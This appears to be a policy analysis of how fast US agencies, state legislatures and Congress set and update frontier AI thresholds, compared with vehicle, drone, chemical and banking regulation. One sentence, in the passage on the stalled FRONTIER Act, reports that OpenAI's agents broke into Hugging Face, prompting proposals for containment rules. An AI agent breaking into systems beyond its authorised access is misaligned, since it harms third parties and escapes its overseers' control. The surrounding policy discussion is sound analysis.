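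NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The third amendment, which took effect 53 days after the agency announced it, extended the one-day limit to five days and removed some duplicate reporting. NHTSA also plans an ordinary rule on crash reporting, which has been pending for five years. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), that rule was still only an item on the agency's 2026 agenda.

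The order is enforceable. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in San Francisco, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But NHTSA can use the order only to collect information, not to make companies drive more safely. The White House must also approve the data collection under the Paperwork Reduction Act, for three years at a time. To renew that approval, NHTSA (2026) opened a 60-day comment period in March, received 14 comments, and then opened a second round that closed on June 25.

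A similar power would let a frontier AI agency set a reporting threshold and change it within weeks. As with the Defense Production Act, the agency would need some other power to delay a model's release.

### California's freeway ban

California requires permits for driverless cars, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict one company without changing a rule. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, six days after the first incident, because it considered the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

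The response took longer than six days suggests. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had entered construction zones on May 18 and that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo paused its freeway rides and filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, then resumed service later in the year. The November ban came 177 days after the May incidents, once the first fixes had failed.

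California's ban covers only freeways, so Waymo still operates on city streets. It can return to freeways once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. The ban has also affected service outside California. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

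California takes much longer to write rules or expand permission. The DMV released draft rules in April 2025 and took comments for 45 days, then revised the draft and took comments for another 15 days, through December 18 (FreightWaves, *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*). The final rules, finished the following spring, let emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The state's utilities commission, which authorizes paid rides, took 198 days to approve a request that Waymo filed in January 2026 (CPUC letter, 2026).

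The DMV could move quickly in November because it had to judge only Waymo's conduct, and Waymo already operated under a permit that the agency could change. Rules, by contrast, need to work for every company, including future ones. An AI agency with permitting power could likewise restrict a single dangerous model within days, but only if the model had already met the agency's threshold for requiring a permit.

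### Why the rules were late

A lack of test methods probably explains most of the delay in standards for automated driving. NHTSA's statute requires its standards to be objective, so a test must give the same result whoever runs it. Braking is easy to test this way. Driving is much harder to test because a car can meet too many different situations to list, and a developer could tune its software to any short list of them. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still researching simulations, tests that mix real and virtual objects, and devices that independently record what happens on a trip. An agency regulating AI would face a similar problem with thresholds based on dangerous capabilities. Compute is easier to measure objectively, which is one reason regulators find compute thresholds attractive even though they measure risk poorly.

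Safety disputes matter more for drones. Some pilots fly small aircraft without broadcasting equipment, and the FAA has to decide whether they or the drones must give way. More data would help, but one side would still have to take on the burden of avoiding collisions. According to Ryan, a [GAO report] published after the FAA reopened comments found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

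Changes of administration set back the vehicle rules more than the drone rules. NHTSA published AV STEP five days before President Biden left office, and his successor withdrew it. In December 2020, near the end of President Trump's first term, NHTSA had asked the public what a federal framework for safe automated driving should contain, and it still had no such framework when Trump returned. For drones, the first Trump administration wrote most of the remote identification rule, and the Biden administration put it into force. The Biden administration also began the work on longer flights that the second Trump administration is finishing. Drone companies wanted these rules because they couldn't expand without them.

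The effect of competing priorities is harder to measure. NHTSA published 14 final rules on a single day in June 2026 to remove obsolete text from its standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Staff could not work on driving standards while they worked on those rules, but removing obsolete text is far easier than writing driving standards, so the 14 rules don't prove that NHTSA neglected the harder job.

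Congress contributed to the delay by failing to pass an automated vehicle law. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have gradually raised the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000 and required companies to show how they were addressing safety. The Senate never voted on its own version, and the old limit still applied when NHTSA exempted Zoox almost nine years after the House vote. For drones, Congress did pass laws with deadlines, which help get an agency working, but the rules were still difficult to write and the FAA missed the deadlines.

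### Which precedent fits frontier AI

Frontier AI currently resembles automated vehicles more than drones. Developers generally don't need federal permission to release a model, so a slow rule leaves the public unprotected while the technology spreads. Companies also have little reason to help the agency finish. With drones, much of the harm from delay fell on the companies, so they pressed for rules.

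The lack of federal driving standards has not obviously made Waymo dangerous. In its own analysis, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The analysis covers only Waymo's cars, so it is weak evidence about Zoox or Tesla. Waymo was also overseen by a permitting authority in California and subject to federal crash reporting and a safety agency that can order recalls. Frontier developers face no close federal equivalent of these controls. A recall would also have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

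Congress could move AI closer to the drone model by requiring approval before release, as Mark and Scher propose. Slow rulemaking would then hold back developers, so the agency would need a way to approve individual models while it wrote the rule. The number of applications should be more manageable than it was for the FAA, which handled thousands of drone exemptions, because few companies build frontier models. But each review would be much harder than checking a film company's plan to fly a camera, and a delay of even a few months would take up a large part of a model's commercial life.

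## How quickly legislatures pass and amend AI thresholds

The second premise of the agility claim is that agencies write rules faster than legislatures pass laws. An agency that needs three years to write a rule is still the faster choice if a legislature needs ten. Measured legislative speed also depends on when the count starts, because a bill can fail in one Congress and return in the next under a new number.

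### The ordinary pace of Congress

Fewer than 2% of the bills introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress became law, not counting those whose text passed inside a larger bill. More than 150 of the bills introduced dealt with AI, and none became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, which cites the Brennan Center. Agencies finish 70% to 90% of the rules they propose, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison, because any member can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing, while an agency usually proposes a rule only after its leaders and the White House have agreed to it.

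The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, is a well-known example of a risk statute that Congress left unchanged for too long. In 1991 an appeals court threw out EPA's ban on most uses of asbestos, reading the act so strictly that EPA largely stopped trying to restrict chemicals already on the market. Congress rewrote the core of the act in June 2016, nearly 25 years after the ruling and nearly 40 years after the act passed in 1976.

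| Clock starts | Time to the 2016 amendment |
|---|---|
| The original act, October 1976 | 39 years 8 months |
| The asbestos ruling, October 1991 | 24 years 8 months |
| Senator Frank Lautenberg's first reform bill, July 2005 | 10 years 11 months |
| The bill that passed, May 2015 | 13 months |

Counting from the asbestos ruling gives the fairest comparison with an agency's update, because the ruling made the problem plain to everyone. Figures like the one in the last row make Congress look quick.

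Legislatures can also take years to amend numerical thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In a May 2014 speech, Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, argued that the figure was too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018, four years after Tarullo's speech and almost eight years after the original act.

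Congress moves faster on narrow bills with few opponents. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. President Trump signed it 11 months after senators first introduced it.

Congress could also amend AI thresholds through the annual defense bill. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, and the 2026 version included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports. A one-line change to a threshold could go into the bill every December if the committee leaders agreed, though the banking threshold suggests that Congress wouldn't make yearly updates.

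### Laws passed within weeks of a crisis

| Event | Law | Days |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, October 26 | 45 |
| WorldCom admits false accounts, June 25, 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30 | 35 |
| Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | Bank rescue, October 3 | 18 |
| President Trump declares a COVID-19 emergency, March 13, 2020 | CARES Act, March 27 | 14 |

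No agency writing an ordinary rule could match these times, but Congress had earlier work to build on. A Senate committee had approved its accounting bill a week before WorldCom's admission, and much of the PATRIOT Act came from proposals that officials had wanted for years. If an AI system caused a disaster in 2027, Congress would likewise have several drafts to choose from.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Eight months later, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law.

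Congress is also slow to correct laws it passes in a hurry. It did not end the government's bulk collection of phone records under the 2001 PATRIOT Act until June 2015. A rushed AI threshold could last as long.

### California, New York and Illinois

States have been much quicker. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. New York also passed its RAISE Act in 2025.

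| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Passed the legislature | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company threshold for the main duties | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue, after amendment |
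| Who can change the thresholds | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | The legislature |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the main safety disclosure duties only in July, so the legislature considered and passed them in about ten weeks. But legislators had already spent a full year arguing over SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after that earlier bill was introduced in February 2024.

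California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself. If it recommends a new threshold on time and the legislature passes an ordinary bill adopting it during the 2027 session, the change would take effect on January 1, 2028, 12 months after the recommendation. A bill passed by a two-thirds vote could take effect immediately. The legislature can also ignore the recommendation, and nobody can sue to make it act.

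The New York legislature replaced the spending threshold in its AI law with a revenue threshold in well under a year. The version it passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for changes, which the legislature passed in early 2026, and the threshold became $500 million in revenue, as in California. The change was easier to make than it would be later because no developer had yet had to comply. The amended law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to carry it out. Like California, New York keeps the compute and revenue figures in the statute.

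Illinois enacted the third law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to publish and follow a safety plan becomes outdated more slowly than a list of required tests, but the compute threshold that determines who has that duty becomes outdated as quickly as any other compute threshold.

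These three states all passed laws, so they overstate how fast a typical state would be. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in each. No state has yet changed its compute threshold, but California is already considering its next law. On December 7, 2026, lawmakers there introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

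### Congress in 2026

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would raise the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. The 269-page draft also covered much else, including a study of content moderation and disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

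On July 23, after seven weeks of feedback, the two introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. They had also changed how the bill identified large developers, which is easy to do while a bill is only a draft. The June draft used revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill lowered the revenue figure to $50 million and added a spending test of $1 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. This is close to the company-based threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

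The bill then stalled. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce their own bill the following week. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor.

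A second round of proposals followed the White House accord of late September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan summarized a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

| Proposal | Who decides what | State laws |
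|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | The text sets a revenue threshold, and the Commerce Department may set minimum quality standards | Blocks state laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The text sets compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and Commerce may raise them | Blocks new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
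| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | The government sets safety standards, tests models and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The descriptions of the last three bills come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. That act was also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, since Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

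All of these bills will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors can reuse the text, but any count of the time since a bill received its number will restart.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this ban would apply at once, while the bill's market of independent auditors would take years to set up. The revised bill avoids that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place.

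### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to an agency

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how Congress might divide the work. The bill itself defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

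A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks
- licensing of the organizations that assess the largest developers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties

Each rule would have to go through notice and comment under section 553. The 180-day deadline is very tight, since the two White House reviews of a rule would use all of it if each took the full 90 days. Past deadlines suggest that the agency would start promptly and finish late.

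Developers' main duties wouldn't depend on the agency finishing those rules on time. The bill itself lists what a safety framework must contain and requires large developers to publish one within a year of enactment. If the agency were slow, developers' duties would only be less detailed.

The power to update the thresholds would be limited. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by rule but could not lower them. The office would have to review the figures at least every two years and publish its reasons on a website. A new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

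With a 60-day comment period, that wait would bring the fixed steps for a simple update to 240 days, compared with 135 for an ordinary major rule with the usual margins. Companies need time to prepare for new duties, but a higher threshold only removes duties, so even the APA's 30-day wait would not apply. In 1997, Congress imposed a similar 180-day wait on increases to the supercomputer export threshold, then cut it to 60 days in 2000 as ordinary computers improved quickly.

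The ban on lowering thresholds is the more serious problem. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the dangerous models, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the agency would need a new act of Congress to cover others like it. Sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that an agency could never extend the rules to them. But the ban means the agency could correct a threshold only if it was set too low, which is the less dangerous error.

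The July text's section on updating thresholds also has a drafting error. It refers to definitions by letter, but the definitions are numbered. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but if an error like this became law, an agency couldn't correct it by rule.

### Emergency powers start sooner than standards

The bills would give the government power over individual models much sooner than they would set general standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt in an emergency almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay "a very, very long wait." At the recent doubling rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI models can finish would grow about 19-fold in that time.

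The difference arises partly because judging one model is quicker than writing a standard for every developer, as California's DMV found with Waymo. The SAFE AI Act's standards would also be unusually ambitious, since they could limit the growth of capabilities or require human oversight of AI research, and nobody has written a rule like that before.

The July FRONTIER Act would grant similar emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. An outside assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Because the Secretary could renew an order, the Act would avoid OSHA's problem of emergency standards expiring before permanent ones are ready. But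 an order would cover a particular developer's model, so it could not replace a threshold.

### Four tasks compared

Whether agencies or legislatures are faster depends on the task.

| Task | Agency | State legislature | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a first threshold | Probably 2.5 to 4.5 years from the start of work | California: under 9 months from bill to signature | No frontier AI law yet |
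| Change a number | About 18 months from first listing for a rule that isn't significant | California: 12 months from recommendation to effect, if all goes well | Dodd-Frank: 4 years from Tarullo's speech |
| Change the measure | EPA's particle standard: 16 years, then 10 | New York: under a year, before the law took effect | Toxic chemicals: almost 25 years from the court ruling |
| Repeal | AI Diffusion rule: 118 days to stop enforcing, 673 to remove | Colorado: under a week to postpone its AI law | Often months for a recent rule, much longer for a statute |

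State legislatures have been the fastest at setting a first threshold. The federal rule that comes closest in speed is the Commerce Department's chip export rule of November 2026, which took effect within days but doesn't cover models sold in the United States.

Agencies can change a numerical threshold faster than Congress can, but probably not faster than California. The evidence on both agencies and California is thin, because the agency figure is an average for all kinds of minor rules and the California figure is an untested timetable. Agencies can also act at any time of year, while a state legislature that doesn't act during its session may have to wait for the next one.

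New York changed its measure quickly, but that is a single case, and the governor had made the change a condition of signing. EPA's long gaps between changes are also a poor comparison, because EPA changed its particle measure as the science developed and was under less pressure than an AI agency would be. The better argument for legislatures is legal, because the July FRONTIER Act would not let the agency replace compute with another measure. Congress would have to make that change, however long it took.

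Repealing or delaying a rule is quick almost everywhere. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature took less than a week of a special session to postpone the state's 2024 AI law by five months. Congress can overturn a recent rule with simple majorities and the President's signature. The fastest route is for the executive branch to stop enforcing a rule. A statute can guard against this by letting someone else enforce it. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in seek its civil penalties, so a federal decision not to enforce it would not end developers' duties.

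### When the two times add

An agency can't set a binding threshold until a legislature gives it the power, so the first threshold takes as long as passing the statute plus writing the rule. Congress gave EPA a workable chemicals law in June 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the asbestos still in use. The ban came seven years and nine months after the statute, which followed a wait of almost 25 years.

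Delegation can still save time later. Let *A* be the months an agency needs for its first rule, *L* the months a legislature needs to change a number, and *U* the months an agency needs to do the same. Leaving the first threshold to an agency costs *A* months once and saves *L* − *U* months at each update, so it comes out ahead after *n* updates if

*n* × (*L* − *U*) > *A*.

Suppose an agency takes 36 months to write its first rule and 18 months to make each update. If Congress would need 48 months for each change, as it did with the banking threshold, the agency saves 30 months per update, and after two updates it has saved more time than the first rule took. If the legislature needs only 12 months, as California's might, every agency update is slower than a legislative change, so the agency never makes up the time it spent on the first rule.

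The legislature can avoid the choice by writing the first number into the statute and letting an agency change it. *A* then drops out, because the threshold exists on the day the law takes effect. The July FRONTIER Act does this for increases. If Congress had enacted it on July 1, 2027, the calendar would have been:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The threshold of 10^26 operations is law |
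| December 28, 2027 | Three sets of rules are due |
| July 1, 2028 | Existing large developers must have published safety frameworks |
| July 1, 2029 | The first review of the thresholds is due |
| About the end of 2030 | A higher threshold takes effect, if the agency proposes it straight after the review and finishes the rule in 12 months |

The first update would come about three and a half years after enactment. At the recent rate, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter would grow about 25-fold in that time. The agency could start earlier, since the bill sets only a maximum gap between reviews, but EPA's record on air standards suggests that agencies rarely do. Congress could speed up the process by requiring yearly reviews, dropping the 180-day wait for increases, and letting the agency move the threshold in both directions.

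## Thresholds that can change without a new rule or statute

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the first update to a threshold could arrive three and a half years after enactment. Congress could avoid much of that wait by setting a threshold that adjusts automatically, or by tying duties to something that changes more slowly than training compute. Other fields of regulation already use most of these designs, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

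### A formula in the statute

Federal civil penalties rise with inflation by formula. A 2015 statute requires agencies to adjust them by January 15 each year, using the consumer price index for the previous October, and exempts the adjustments from notice and comment. Adjustments worth less than $100 million a year generally skip White House review too, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memorandum from the President's budget director (Vought, 2026). An AI statute could use a similar formula to tie a compute threshold to chip supply.

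The penalty formula failed in 2026 because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 index, and the statute provides no substitute. Vought canceled the year's adjustment, warning that any other calculation would create "significant and disruptive litigation risks." The Labor Department's notice appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on May 27, more than four months after the deadline. Skipping the adjustment probably did little harm, because prices rise only a few percent in a year. But a compute threshold that went a year without adjustment could be too low by a factor of 2.5, so an AI statute should name a backup index.

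The choice of index also matters a great deal. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) needed a growth rate for AI computing to forecast how many models would cross various thresholds. One source gave 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. Over three years, a threshold indexed to the first rate would rise 39-fold, and one indexed to the second would rise 250-fold.

### Relative thresholds

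A relative threshold covers whoever is at the frontier at the time. For example, a statute could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would meet this test through 2028. They expected the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to grow from 2 in April 2025 to 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. These counts may be too low because their database leaves out many less prominent models. Even so, an agency could plan its staffing much more easily around the relative threshold.

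Performance can also define the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under either definition, a developer can't be sure during training that its model will qualify, because that depends partly on what competitors release. Laws probably use compute, revenue and spending partly for this reason.

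Other proposals respond to the speed of progress. Under a formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a company crosses the threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as they did before, measured over at least three months. On Epoch's capability index, for example, a company that had been gaining 14 points a year would have to gain 17.5 points in three months. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from Basel III, the international banking standards that let regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows quickly. Its requirements for AI developers would tighten during surges in capability and relax in calmer periods. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold. But a trigger based only on acceleration would miss a model that became dangerous through steady progress.

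### Duties attached to the company

Under the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, a company would have duties if it spent enough, whatever models it built. They cite financial regulation as a precedent, where many requirements depend on the size of the institution because its products change quickly. Regulators wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and again before a decision likely to make its systems much more capable or risky. The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as an employee stealing the company's training methods.

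A developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies, but it doesn't address the case of a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

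### Outside technical standards

An agency can make an outside body's technical standard binding by naming it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A standards body could, for instance, write the method for counting training compute and revise it as training changes. But the agency would have to act again to adopt each revision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), incorporation covers only the approved edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." OSHA adopted many industry standards in the early 1970s, and most of them were still unchanged in 2012.

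An agency could avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish which current standard they follow and explain any departures from it. New editions would then affect developers immediately, but developers would have more freedom to choose a weak standard.

### Orders, licenses and registration

An order to one company is generally not a rule, so the agency doesn't need to take public comments on it. California's motor vehicle department used this power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. NHTSA also collects crash reports under an order. An AI agency could attach conditions to a developer's license and change them as the developer's models changed. But each order covers only the companies it names, so others have to guess what the agency would require of them.

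*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before selling them. They would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they knew about. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration and quickly stop sales, including those by foreign developers, but it could not recall downloaded weights.

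Hadfield's first threshold would have been just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. She chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not the point where models become dangerous. A badly placed threshold does less harm in this design because a developer who crosses it only has to share information.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators to turn that outcome into tests and requirements, and every developer would have to hire one. These regulators could rewrite their tests as often as the technology required. They could lose their licenses if their methods failed to achieve the outcome.

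The nearest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates securities brokers under the SEC's supervision, but it is only a partial one because FINRA has no competitors and the SEC must approve its rules. Letting private regulators change their requirements without approval would save more time, but the government would need enough expertise to notice when those regulators were doing a poor job.

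### A default that applies if the agency is late

In 1984 Congress banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land and told EPA to set treatment standards. Congress expected EPA to miss deadlines, so the statute included "hammers," strict requirements that would apply automatically if EPA did not act in time. The table combines the deadlines in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* with EPA's record.

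| Wastes | Deadline | Default without EPA action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Ban | EPA issued its rule a day early |
| "California list" of liquid and other wastes | July 8, 1987 | Ban | EPA issued standards for some on the deadline, and the ban applied to others |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | Landfill only under strict conditions | EPA issued standards for some, and the default applied to the rest |
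| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Landfill only under strict conditions | EPA issued its rule in June 1989 |
| Last third | May 8, 1990 | Ban | EPA issued its rule on the deadline |
| Wastes listed after the 1984 law | Six months after listing | None | EPA missed the deadline |

The last row is the most informative because it shows the same agency working on the same kind of problem without a hammer. An environmental group sued, and EPA issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The hammers probably worked partly because companies needed the standards to dispose of their waste legally and so had little to gain from delay. The defaults also applied in practice. In 1989 EPA confirmed that they barred certain high-arsenic wastes from landfills because it had set no standard for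 them.

Congress also let EPA postpone a ban nationally for up to two years where treatment capacity was lacking, or give an individual applicant up to two one-year extensions, according to EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988).

Deadline pressure lowered the quality of the last rule. EPA let companies dilute some wastes until they were no longer flammable or corrosive, although it knew that dilution might leave toxic chemicals behind. Needleman (1994) writes in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that time constraints and the hammers led the agency to put that problem aside indefinitely. Industry and environmental groups sued, and in 1992 a court struck down parts of the rule.

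An AI statute could automatically lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations if the agency missed a review. Developers would press the agency to finish the review, and they would hesitate to challenge a new threshold if winning brought back the stricter 10^25 default. But an administration that preferred the default could get it by skipping the review.

### One threshold under four designs

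Suppose a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations on July 1, 2027, and by January 1, 2029, 18 months later, it covers too many harmless models. The table follows it under four designs:

- The agency amends the fixed number through an ordinary rule. It begins in January 2029 and takes 18 months, the average for rules that aren't significant.
- The formula raises the threshold every six months in line with chip supply, which grows 2.5-fold a year.
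- The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. That run starts at 10^27 operations and doubles every six months, the long-run pace according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
- With orders, the agency exempts individual developers after giving each a month to respond.

| Date | Fixed number | Formula | Relative threshold | Agency orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
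| July 1, 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 1, 2028 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| July 1, 2028 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| January 1, 2029 | 10^26, amendment begins | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^26, agency proposes exemptions |
| February 1, 2029 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 10^26, except for exempt developers |
| July 1, 2030 | New number takes effect | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^26, except for exempt developers |
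| Who can sue | Developers or safety groups, over a missed deadline or the final rule | Anyone the update harms, but mainly over the arithmetic or the statute itself | A developer near the line, over the estimate of the largest run | A developer that the agency refuses to exempt, or a group harmed by an exemption |

The relative threshold could produce awkward lawsuits, because the size of the largest training run is usually a competitor's secret. Safety groups would have to show that a change harmed them or their members before a court would hear their case, which could be difficult under any of the four designs.

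By contrast, none of the three thresholds would cover a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in January 2029. The fixed threshold would be about three times too high, the formula's 13 times and the relative threshold 27 times. The agency could cover that model within weeks only by issuing an order, and only if the statute let it act below the general threshold.

### Objections and replies

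The main objection to formulas is that they keep raising the threshold even when better training methods make smaller models dangerous. Adding an index of training efficiency would help in principle, but experts would have trouble agreeing on one. Formulas are therefore better for keeping the number of covered models manageable than for tracking danger.

Relative thresholds and company-based duties both miss small developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, so that a specialized biology model could qualify even if it is not at the general frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for a world in which many companies can build dangerous models, but they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

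Orders give companies less warning than rules and make favoritism easier. Publishing each order with its reasons would reduce both problems and take little time. Developers choose and pay private regulators, which gives those regulators a reason to be lenient. Hadfield replies that a regulator that became too lenient could lose its license and its whole market. She claims only that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public agencies, which are also open to capture. But the threat of losing a license works only if the government can detect leniency before a disaster, and tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature.

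Opponents could also argue that a design giving an agency or a private body broad discretion unconstitutionally hands over Congress's power. This risk looks manageable. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which the FCC resets a fee every quarter with help from a private administrator. The Court found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC kept the final decision. A statute that stated the threshold's purpose and left the final decision to the agency would have a similar defense.

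In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) answer several of these objections. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later. The government would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts before an emergency, perhaps including a reserve corps from private companies. They would also let an agency define "frontier model". They cite SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, which they consider obsolete within months because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1.

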